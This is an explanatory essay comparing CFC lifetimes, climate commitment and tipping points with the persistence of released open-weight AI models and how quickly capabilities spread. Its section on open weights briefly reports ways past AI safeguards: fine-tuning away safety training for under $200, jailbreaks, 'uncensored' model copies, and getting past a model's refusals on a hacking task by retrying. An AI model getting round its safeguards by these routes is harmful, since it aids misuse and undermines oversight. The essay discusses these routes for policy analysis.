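# Committed damage, atmospheric lifetimes and tipping points as models for AI points of no return

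## What do the atmospheric terms mean, and what would make them useful for AI?

Three ideas from atmospheric science concern harm that outlasts the act that caused it. Some gases stay in the air for decades. Past emissions can lead to changes that have not yet happened. And some large parts of the climate system, such as ice sheets, may have thresholds past which they shift to a different state and do not easily return. Each idea has an exact meaning, and scientists can measure or at least estimate the quantities involved.

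People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up similar language. They describe models that nobody can recall once a company has published them, abilities that spread permanently, and a point of no return after which humans no longer have control. It is less clear whether this resemblance teaches us anything about AI, and answering that requires first defining the physical terms.

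### Persistence, commitment and threshold

Burn some toast in a kitchen and open the window. If the draught replaces one roomful of air an hour, and the smoke keeps mixing evenly with the air in the room, about 37% of the smoke remains after one hour, 14% after two and 5% after three. The draught takes out a fixed share of whatever is left, so the loss is quick at first and then slow. Scientists describe the removal of many gases from the atmosphere in the same way. If N₀ is the starting amount and τ is the gas's *atmospheric lifetime*, the amount left after a time t is

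N(t) = N₀ e^(−t/τ)

provided nobody adds any more. The lifetime is the time in which natural removal would cut the gas to about 37% of its starting amount. It is easy to misread as the date on which the gas is gone, when in fact more than a third is still there. For the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and spray-can gases that damaged the ozone layer, the lifetime runs to decades or longer. Carbon dioxide is awkward, because several processes remove it at very different speeds and no single lifetime describes them all.

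The smoke in the room is a *stock*, the amount that has built up, and the smoke coming off the toaster each minute is a *flow*. Halving the flow does not halve the stock, and if a substance has a long lifetime, its stock can keep growing for years while people cut the flow.

*Commitment* is the future change that past actions already imply, given a stated assumption about what people do next. Suppose someone turns up the radiators in a cold house, and the living room has so far reached 16 degrees. If the radiators stay at that setting, the room may climb to 20, because the walls and furniture are still soaking up heat. If someone shuts off the boiler, the room may warm by another half a degree while the radiators give off the heat they hold, and then cool. The committed warming would be four degrees under the first assumption and half a degree under the second. Climate scientists work with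 both versions. The *constant-composition commitment* is the further warming they expect if greenhouse gas concentrations stay at their present level, and the *zero emissions commitment* (ZEC) is the further warming or cooling they expect after carbon dioxide emissions stop completely. People tend to leave out the assumption when they repeat the idea. *IPCC vocabulary* (2023), a simplified glossary, defines commitment as climate change already underway "which cannot be stopped". Applied to the house, that definition would wrongly imply that shutting off the boiler makes no difference.

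A *tipping point* is a threshold past which feedbacks within a system carry it to a different state without further pushing. Climate Words' *Tipping Point* compares thresholds to the last drop that makes a glass overflow and to the piece whose removal topples a Jenga tower, a stack of loose wooden blocks. Only the tower resembles a tipping point as defined here, because once it starts to fall it keeps falling under its own weight, and putting the block back doesn't rebuild it. The glass stops spilling when the pouring stops, and tipping a little out brings the water back below the rim.

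Even a true tipping point may be reversible. The IPCC's *Annex I* (2023), a glossary from the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly", which leaves room for reversible cases. Some systems recover when earlier conditions are restored, while others show *hysteresis*, which means that undoing the change requires pushing conditions back well beyond the point at which it began. A *tipping element* is a large part of the climate system that may have a tipping point. An *overshoot* is a temporary passage beyond a threshold or target, followed by a return.

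Persistence, commitment and threshold are therefore independent of one another. Smoke lingers in the kitchen, but burning more toast never makes the kitchen produce smoke by itself. The glass has a sharp threshold but no lasting effect beyond a wet table. The house has more warming to come without any threshold. The properties can also combine, as when a long-lived gas keeps the air warm for long enough to tip an ice sheet. But evidence that a harm lasts doesn't show that it has a tipping point, and anyone who claims both has to argue for each.

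### Four senses of "irreversible"

The IPCC calls a disturbed state irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. This is narrower than ordinary usage because it depends on the time scale and counts only natural recovery. The loss of a forest that needs two centuries to regrow is irreversible over fifty years but not over the much longer periods geologists study. A state can also count as irreversible even if people could reverse it, for example by planting trees or using machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

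Outside climate science, "irreversible" covers at least four situations. Some changes are physically impossible to undo, such as the loss of an unrecorded language when its last speaker dies. Others are impossible to undo within a human lifetime. A melted ice sheet could grow again, but only over many thousands of cold years. Some changes can be undone but at great expense, as when a city considers tearing out its motorways and restoring the streets underneath. Finally, people could undo some changes, perhaps easily, except that nobody remains who is both able and willing. If a club needs every founder's consent to amend its rules, and one founder dies, the rules can never be changed.

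Climate science has a rough counterpart to part of this division. In its glossary, the IPCC distinguishes hard limits to adaptation, where no action can avoid an intolerable risk, from soft limits, where options may exist but are not currently available. Soft limits, unlike hard ones, can move when money or technology becomes available.

The four senses are worth keeping apart because their remedies differ. Where natural processes are slow, people can wait or look for an artificial means of removal. Where the obstacle is cost, they can set money aside beforehand. Where the danger is that nobody able and willing to act will remain, the remedy is to keep such people in place. How to do that is a question about institutions, which atmospheric chemistry doesn't help answer, because the rate at which sunlight breaks up CFC molecules doesn't depend on who is in government.

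### The vocabulary on the AI side

A modern AI model consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Most people use a *hosted model*, which runs on the developer's servers and which the developer can change or withdraw. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights and run them independently. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such models, points out that nobody can recall them after release. Users can also get past the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model further on their own examples) or jailbreaking (wording requests so that the safeguards fail). According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open.

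Such a release is irreversible in a practical sense, because of cost and unwillingness rather than physics. Deleting a file takes about a second, but the copies sit on an unknown number of machines, whose owners may not want to delete them. This obstacle may be just as firm in practice as slow chemistry, but a new law or a changed incentive could in principle weaken it.

*Capability diffusion* is the spread of an AI ability from its first developers to many others, through release, copying, cheaper computing or independent rediscovery. A model's abilities can therefore appear elsewhere even if the company that built it never publishes the weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations says open-weight models catch up with closed systems in "only a few months". That is more useful than saying "the technology is spreading", because readers can check it against the next release.

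The remaining terms describe societies more than software. *Path dependence* is a process in which early events shape which later outcomes remain likely or affordable. *Lock-in* is a state of affairs that persists because the means or motives to change it have weakened. The IPCC also defines lock-in, applying it to infrastructure, institutions and habits that past developments constrain, so the two fields share this term without needing an analogy. In AI writing, a *point of no return* is the time after which people can no longer substantially reduce the risk. It may come well before any visible harm, and people may not notice when they pass it.

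### When an analogy supports a conclusion

Comparing a CFC to a file of model weights is an argument by analogy, and philosophers have worked out fairly carefully when such arguments deserve belief. Much of the later discussion starts from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, who in the 1960s set out analogies in a table, with the familiar thing (the source) in the left column and the thing under investigation (the target) in the right. Similarities between the two run horizontally across the table, and the relations that explain why one feature goes with another run vertically, within a column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) applies her table to Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that Mars might support life, as Earth does, because both planets orbit the sun, have moons and turn on an axis. Reid identified many similarities but had very little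 idea which of them, if any, had to do with life.

Hesse also sorted the features themselves, using terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the standard example, in which billiard balls stand in for the molecules of a gas. Shared features, such as having mass, make up the *positive analogy*. Features that the balls have and molecules lack, such as colour, make up the *negative analogy*. Features of the balls that may or may not carry over, such as how they scatter when they collide, make up the *neutral analogy*. The neutral analogy makes a comparison useful because it gives researchers something to find out. If a writer already knows whether each feature is shared, the comparison may still be vivid, but it won't lead to new discoveries.

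She also distinguished material from formal analogy. Material analogy rests on observable likenesses, such as that between an echo and a reflection. Formal analogy rests on shared structure. For example, one equation describes both a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit, though they look nothing alike. Smoke in a kitchen and a gas in the atmosphere are formally analogous, since the equation for N(t) fits both. If copies of an AI model also disappeared at a rate proportional to their number, the equation would fit them too, and a model's "lifetime" would be a literal quantity. Someone would have to show that copies do disappear this way, because shared structure of a looser kind is easy to find and may support no useful inference. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line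 segments. But the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups gives no reason to think that congruent line segments do.

Hesse wanted the vertical relations in the source to be causal, and she rejected any analogy whose target was known to lack something essential. For example, physicists had modelled heat as a fluid, but she thought this analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved. Both conditions are probably too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. His prediction was correct, although he knew of no causal link between those features and attraction to metal points. Which features are essential also depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

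Paul Bartha's later account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "articulation model", keeps what was sound in Hesse but doesn't count similarities. Bartha requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further feature the argument transfers. He also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference known to break it. The search for life on Mars shows why the connection matters more than the resemblance. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and Mars today, which is also frozen, resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the analogy supports life on Mars today less strongly than life on early Mars.

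Hesse thought that a material analogy could sometimes confirm a hypothesis. Bartha disagrees because he considers the analogy part of what people already know. In his view, it can make a hypothesis worth taking seriously but cannot count as new evidence for it. Bartha's position seems safer for comparisons between the atmosphere and AI. Facts about ozone can suggest what to look for in the spread of AI models, but finding out whether it is there requires evidence about AI models.

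### What analogies do in AI policy

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI and gives reasons to think that a figure of speech can do harm. He traces the influence of analogies from what engineers choose to research to how judges read statutes. For over a decade the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict beside land, sea and air, which supported a larger military role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. People who call data "oil" treat it as the property of whoever extracts it, while people who call it "labour" assign it to those who generate it.

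The closest case to this report's subject is the debate over whether researchers should publish AI systems that others could misuse. Advocates of openness have drawn an analogy with computer security, where publishing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders because they can patch it. Maas objects that nobody can assume this for AI, since the weakness an AI system exploits may be social, and social weaknesses can be far harder or impossible to fix. In Bartha's terms, the argument for publication relies on a connection between disclosure and repair in the source (computer security) that may not hold in the target (AI).

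But the evidence for influence is uneven. Most of it consists of case histories, which cannot easily separate the effect of a word from the interests of those who chose it. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment in which participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures resembling public health. Even in the "virus" group, a smaller majority still favoured law and order, which suggests that metaphors shift opinions but seldom determine them.

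None of the 55 analogies in the Institute for Law & AI survey is the ozone layer or a climate tipping point. The nearest are AI as an "environmental pollutant", which refers to energy use and supply chains, and AI as a "societal pollutant" that degrades online information. The survey also mentions critical thresholds, under "complex adaptive system", and lock-in, under changes to incentives. Pollution imagery has since become common, and the examples Nerlich (2024) gathered include an "oil spill" into the information ecosystem. By late 2025, Making Science Public (2025) had reported dozens of new academic papers on metaphors for AI. With so many comparisons in use, a way of sorting them is overdue.

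### Four tests

Hesse's and Bartha's requirements, and Maas's concern about how comparisons affect policy, suggest four questions for anyone who describes AI in atmospheric terms.

1. Which quantity builds up or changes? Tonnes of a gas will do, and so will copies of a model. "Momentum" will not, unless the writer can say how to measure it.
2. What prevents return? The answer might be slow chemistry, a feedback, expense, or the absence of anyone willing to act. Without an answer there is no vertical relation to carry from one column to the other.
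3. What time scale or threshold follows, and what observation would show it to be wrong? "A few months" passes this test. "Soon" does not.
4. Which decision changes? The comparison should alter some choice that the plain words "hard to undo" would have left as it was.

The last test is the hardest, but physical concepts can pass it. Suppose a regulator has money to prevent some releases of a pollutant and knows only that the harm is hard to undo. If the harm grows in proportion to the stock, preventing any one release avoids about as much harm as preventing any other, and acting late is still worthwhile. If the stock is just short of a tipping point, preventing the next few releases matters a great deal. If the stock is already far past a tipping point, preventing more releases may achieve little, and the money might do more good helping people cope. The regulator should spend the money differently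 in each case, even though the harm is hard to undo in all three.

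## Why did ozone loss continue after CFCs were banned?

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. According to *Stratospheric Ozone* (Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues, 2026), about 90% of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins some 10 to 15 kilometres up. There it absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet (UV) light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs and related chemicals because the chlorine and bromine in them destroy ozone. They later agreed to phase these chemicals out, and the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, now says the phase-out is 99.5% complete.

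The amount in the air has fallen much less. Ozone-destroying substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen only about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), a release from the WMO, the UN's weather agency. The two figures are compatible because the first describes a flow and the second describes a stock, the amount already in the air.

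### How chlorine reaches the ozone

When CFC gas leaks from an old refrigerator, winds spread it through the lower atmosphere of both hemispheres within a year or two, even though it is heavier than air. Nothing there destroys it. CFCs barely dissolve in rain, and they don't react with the natural chemicals that clean most pollutants out of the air. Manufacturers liked this stability because it made CFCs safe to have in a kitchen. A slow circulation lifts the gas into the stratosphere, mainly over the tropics, and carries it towards the poles. On average, the air in the stratosphere over Antarctica left the lower atmosphere more than five years earlier.

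High in the stratosphere, UV light is strong enough to break chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules. A free chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), then gives it up to a passing oxygen atom (O):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start the cycle again. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound, so even a trace of chlorine does a lot of damage.

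Antarctica has the worst losses because of its cold. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, encircles the continent and traps frigid air. Below about −78 °C, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the cloud particles turn less reactive chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight easily splits. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone within weeks through a related cycle that doesn't need free oxygen atoms. NASA's *2026 Antarctic OMPS and MERRA-2 Ozone* (2026) defines the ozone hole as the region south of 40°S with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone overhead. A hundred Dobson units would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure and 0 °C.

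By early summer the vortex breaks up, ozone-rich air flows in, and the hole closes. Much of the chlorine remains, so another hole opens the following spring.

### Why removal is slow

Sunlight destroys CFCs only high in the atmosphere, where there is little of the gas. Lower down, the ozone layer shields them by absorbing most of the UV light that could break them up. Only 2 or 3% of the atmosphere's air lies above 25 kilometres, and the rest takes a long time to circulate through that region. CFC-12 lasts longer than CFC-11 because UV light breaks it up less easily, and it generally has to rise higher first. The chlorine released from CFCs sinks back to the lower atmosphere within several years, and rain washes it out, but more CFCs rise from below in the meantime.

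The decay formula for smoke in a kitchen, N(t) = N₀ e^(−t/τ), applies here too. Standard estimates of the lifetime τ are about 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. After 50 years without emissions, e^(−50/52), or 38%, of the CFC-11 would remain, along with e^(−50/102), or 61%, of the CFC-12. Methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent that the treaty also controls, has a lifetime of only about five years because, unlike CFCs, it reacts with natural chemicals in the lower atmosphere.

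| Gas | Lifetime | Left after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl chloroform | about 5 years | 14% | under 0.01% | almost none |
| CFC-11 | about 52 years | 83% | 38% | 15% |
| CFC-12 | about 102 years | 91% | 61% | 38% |

These figures assume that emissions have stopped. If people still emit an amount E each year, the stock N changes by roughly E − N/τ a year. For CFC-12, N/τ is about 1% of the stock, so the stock keeps growing until annual emissions fall to about 1% of it. If emissions are 4% of the stock and the world halves them, the stock still rises by about 1% the next year.

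Combined emissions of ozone-destroying gases fell steeply from the late 1980s, but atmospheric chlorine and bromine levels began to decline only around the turn of the century, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022). Ozone loss therefore continued after the restrictions began, and for about a decade the chlorine and bromine causing it were still increasing.

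Dichloromethane, a solvent the treaty doesn't control, has a short atmospheric lifetime. Its emissions are still growing, and at their current level they lower average global ozone by about 1 Dobson unit. According to NOAA's assessment, ending those emissions would "rapidly reverse" the loss. No cut in CFC-12 emissions could reverse its damage that quickly, because CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere much longer.

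### Banks

The treaty limits production and consumption, but CFCs can keep escaping long after factories stop making them. The CFCs not yet released, called *banks*, remain in old refrigerators and air conditioners and in the bubbles of insulating foam. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) quotes a NOAA and NASA report on the chemicals that persist in building insulation and landfills. The agencies project that the Antarctic hole will recover around the late 2060s as emissions from these old uses taper off.

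A bank is a second stock of gas that leaks into the stock already in the air. In an invented example, the air holds 100 units of a gas with a lifetime of 50 years, and old foam holds another 50 units and leaks 2% of what remains each year. In the first year the air loses about two units and gains about one, so the amount in the air falls about half as fast as it would without the foam. After 50 years the air holds 55 units, compared with 37 without the foam.

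People can collect and destroy the CFCs in banks, such as the gas in a refrigerator, but nobody has a practical way to collect CFCs from the atmosphere. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the treaty's members approved another method for destroying concentrated CFCs, which uses a steam plasma arc.

Researchers can't measure banks, the CFCs still held in existing equipment and foam, directly. They estimate them from production records and the rate at which each kind of product leaks, and these estimates are uncertain enough to hide new production. When scientists noticed that CFC-11 in the atmosphere was declining more slowly than expected, they concluded that someone was still emitting it. They traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to one region, and substantial reductions followed. But in its 2022 assessment, NOAA could not determine whether all of these emissions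 had stopped, partly because estimates of leakage from banks were too uncertain.

### Putting a date on recovery

To estimate when the ozone layer will recover, scientists combine the ozone-depleting gases into one index, *equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine* (EESC). They start from concentrations measured near the ground, allow for the years that air takes to reach the stratosphere, and estimate how much of each gas UV light will have broken up by then. They add up the chlorine, counting each bromine atom as roughly 60 chlorine atoms because bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently. They usually judge recovery against the index's 1980 value, from before the ozone hole became conspicuous.

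A second method is to ask when ozone itself will return to its 1980 level. NOAA's 2022 assessment gives these dates:

- around 2066 over the Antarctic
- around 2045 over the Arctic
- around 2040 for the average of the rest of the world

They assume current policies continue. The full text of the next review, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year.

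The two methods can give recovery dates decades apart. In the 2022 assessment, average ozone outside the polar regions is expected to recover by 2040, but the chlorine index for the mid-latitudes, the regions between the tropics and the poles, doesn't return to its 1980 value until 2066. The main reason for the gap is that carbon dioxide and methane cool the upper stratosphere and alter its circulation, which increases ozone. Ozone can therefore recover while CFCs are still in the atmosphere.

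Ozone in the upper stratosphere is increasing. In the 2022 assessment, ozone in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions showed no sign of recovery, although models had simulated a small recovery in the mid-latitudes. Scientists had only low confidence in the evidence that total ozone outside the Antarctic had begun to recover.

### A small hole, then a large one

The ozone hole was much larger in 2026 than in 2025. Between 7 September and 13 October 2025 it covered an average of 18.7 million square kilometres, the fifth smallest area since 1992. WMO (2026) also measured the missing mass of ozone, which peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with a 1990–2010 mean of 50.1 million. Over the same weeks of 2026 the hole averaged 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026) and NASA ranked it the seventh largest by mean seasonal area in 48 years of monitoring.

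The difference between the 2025 and 2026 ozone holes was mostly due to weather, not a jump in chlorine. In August 2025 a weaker polar vortex than usual kept the Antarctic stratosphere relatively warm. In August and September 2026 the large atmospheric waves that normally rise from below and disturb the vortex were weak, so its strongest winds stayed several degrees of latitude further from the pole and enclosed a larger area of cold air. The 2026 hole was wide but not exceptionally deep. The lowest reading over the South Pole was 105 Dobson units, compared with a record of 92 in October 2006, according to *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), a release from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado.

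Such weather easily hides the trend. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, told NOAA that the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine were still at their 2000 levels. Spread evenly over 26 years, that is an improvement of roughly 0.13 million square kilometres a year. From 2025 to 2026 the hole grew by 6.3 million square kilometres, enough to offset nearly half a century of improvement at that rate.

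One season is therefore very weak evidence about recovery. WMO's headline that the small hole of 2025 "confirms" the long-term trend overstates the evidence, and reading the large hole of 2026 as a sign of failure would be the same mistake. The concentration of the gases themselves is better evidence. In the lower atmosphere, chlorine from the controlled long-lived gases fell by about 15 parts per trillion a year between 2016 and 2020, close to what scientists had projected. Uncontrolled short-lived gases, mostly from industry, added back about 2 parts per trillion a year.

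### A slipping date

Scientists have pushed back the projected recovery date. In the 2006 assessment, the mid-latitude chlorine index was projected to return to its 1980 value in 2049. In the 2022 assessment, the date was 2066, so recovery was no closer than it had been 16 years earlier. Different calculation methods explain some of the change, but the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*, a notice of research into this 17-year discrepancy, also points to continuing emissions.

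The treaty exempts ozone-destroying substances used as feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. The exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape and that production would decline. Production has instead been rising, and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate that emissions are typically 3.6% of production, about seven times the assumed rate. Their projections to 2100 show that, without further measures, emissions at 3.6% rather than 0.5% could delay the recovery of the mid-latitude ozone layer by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11.

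In the projections, the additional emissions seriously delay recovery but do not prevent it. Factories could shorten the delay by leaking less.

### Long-lasting damage without a point of no return

Ozone can recover because sunlight keeps making it. UV light splits ordinary oxygen molecules into single atoms, which join other oxygen molecules to form ozone. Chlorine speeds up ozone's destruction, so ozone recovers as chlorine declines, and this reversal is faster than that of ice sheet loss.

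The chemistry has a threshold, since the polar clouds form only below a certain temperature. But the clouds evaporate when the air warms, and the hole closes every year. Ozone loss doesn't produce more CFCs, so no feedback keeps the damage going once the CFCs have left the air. By the IPCC's definition, the damage might count as irreversible over twenty years, though not over two centuries.

How long CFCs stay in the air is well known. A tonne of CFC-12 that leaks in 2027 will leave about 610 kilograms in the air in 2077, whatever governments do in the meantime. How much more will leak is much less certain, which is much of the reason recovery dates are hard to predict. Destroying CFC-12 before it escapes still helps, however late it happens, because it keeps out of the air gas that could otherwise stay there for a century.

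## Does a released AI model persist as a CFC does?

A developer can withdraw a hosted AI model, much as a technician can collect the CFC-12 still inside an old refrigerator. An open-weight model is like gas that has already leaked. An example of each came in June 2026, a day apart.

### Two models withdrawn, one released

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Officials cited a possible jailbreak of the safeguards against cyberattacks, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The US had previously put export controls on the chips used to train AI models, but never on a model. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to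 Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Less than three weeks later the department relented. It first let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted (Aaj News, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). By 1 July people around the world could use Fable 5 again (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The two sides disagreed about whether the danger had justified the order. The government said the jailbreak amounted to a working cyber weapon. According to Lawfare, Anthropic held that it had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which also turned up in other public models. Still, the order did stop access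 to the models, which returned once it was lifted.

On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. A government that wanted to withdraw the model a week later could have pressed Z.ai to delete the files from its website, but everyone who had already downloaded them would have kept their copies.

Sites where developers publish models, such as Hugging Face, can also take a model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal significantly hinders many casual wrongdoers, but determined ones can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can't reliably repair the copies either. When a company fixes a flaw in a model it hosts, every user gets the fix, but people who run open weights themselves can ignore it.

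They can also remove the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. The Centre for Future Generations found thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face. Sometimes removal isn't necessary. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

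A developer can recall a hosted model only while its weights stay private, and someone could steal them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, though AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### Copies multiply instead of decaying

A single lifetime describes how long CFC-12 remains dangerous, because a molecule that has survived for ninety years is as harmful to ozone as a new one. The "lifetime" of a released model could mean at least three things: how long copies survive, how long others would need to reach the same capability without access to the model, and how long the model remains dangerous as newer models and defences appear. These periods can differ by decades.

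Copies of a released AI model could survive indefinitely. The decay formula for CFCs doesn't fit them, because nothing removes a fixed share of the world's copies each year, and anyone who has a copy can make a perfect duplicate.

Even if copies disappeared quickly, a released model would very likely persist. Suppose 10,000 people download a model, and each has an even chance of deleting it in any given year. After ten years about ten copies remain, and the chance that none remains is roughly 1 in 17,500. That assumes nobody makes a new copy, but any remaining owner could put the file back online.

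The number of copies is also a poor guide to the harm. Ten tonnes of CFC-12 destroy about ten times as much ozone as one tonne, but ten unused copies of a model do no more harm than one. The harm depends much more on whether someone with bad intentions can find a copy and has the computers to run it.

### How soon others would get there anyway

If a company keeps a model's weights private, other developers may still build a model as capable. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this tends to happen and why the followers usually stay behind the leading developers.

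Two kinds of progress make training cheaper. Chips provide more computing per dollar, and better algorithms need less computing for the same result. Let i be the money a developer spends on computing for training. A function f_h converts this money into an amount of computing, and a function f_a converts the computing into the performance p of the finished model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve, a given level of performance costs less each year (the paper's *access effect*), and a given budget buys better performance (its *performance effect*).

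Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over roughly this period, the computing that AI chips provided per dollar doubled about every two years, and the computing needed for image recognition halved about every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost about every six and a half months, so a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $170,000 five years later. Language models may not follow the same rates, but even much slower progress would eventually let small companies afford an expensive capability.

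Meanwhile, the largest developers can spend their $100 million on a better model. Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers who all want capability X. A large company reaches it first, then a medium-sized firm, and finally a single person can afford it. By then, the large company is well ahead again.

The leaders can lose this advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further spending achieves little and others can catch up. A leader can also give the advantage away by publishing its model's weights, since others then don't have to pay for the training.

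### Measuring the lag

The research institute Epoch AI estimates how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests). It then found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that open model. The lag averaged four months. It would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

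Epoch AI gives two reasons why the real lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports the first reason, putting the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

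Governments particularly worry about cyberattacks, so AISI has its own tests for them. It gave models 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

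The simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on a cyber index in October 2026.

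Anyone can download the weights of the largest open models, but an ordinary home computer can't run them. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the largest model that would fit in the memory of a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. It then compared the trend in the best models that would fit with the trend at the frontier (the most capable models available at the time). Their average lag behind the frontier ranged from about 6 months on one index to about 12 months on a ranking by users' preferences. Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

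| Source | Date | What trails what | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models behind best closed models, general index | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Best open-weight models behind best closed models, cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Best open-weight model behind best closed models, cyberattacks | 6–7 months |
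| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Models on one gaming card behind the frontier | 6–12 months |

None of these numbers directly measures how long others would have needed if a particular company had not published its weights. Developers of open-weight models can build on one another's releases, so each release may shorten the wait for the next. The lag between countries is a rough alternative. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. But Chinese developers can also learn from American models, so even this lag may be shorter than the time they would need on their own.

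CFCs have no counterpart to this. If a factory prevents a tonne of CFC-12 from leaking, no natural process puts another tonne in the air seven months later.

### Time to prepare

A lag gives defenders some warning. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this lag an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

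Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Governments can realistically watch the frontier, because only a few developers can afford to work there. But a fixed capability gets cheaper every year. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

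So she opposes trying to stop the spread indefinitely, but supports delaying it. The buffer she describes starts when people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. Better testing can make it start earlier, and keeping frontier models private for a while can extend it. During the buffer, governments could help the operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues that adaptation should complement restrictions on AI.

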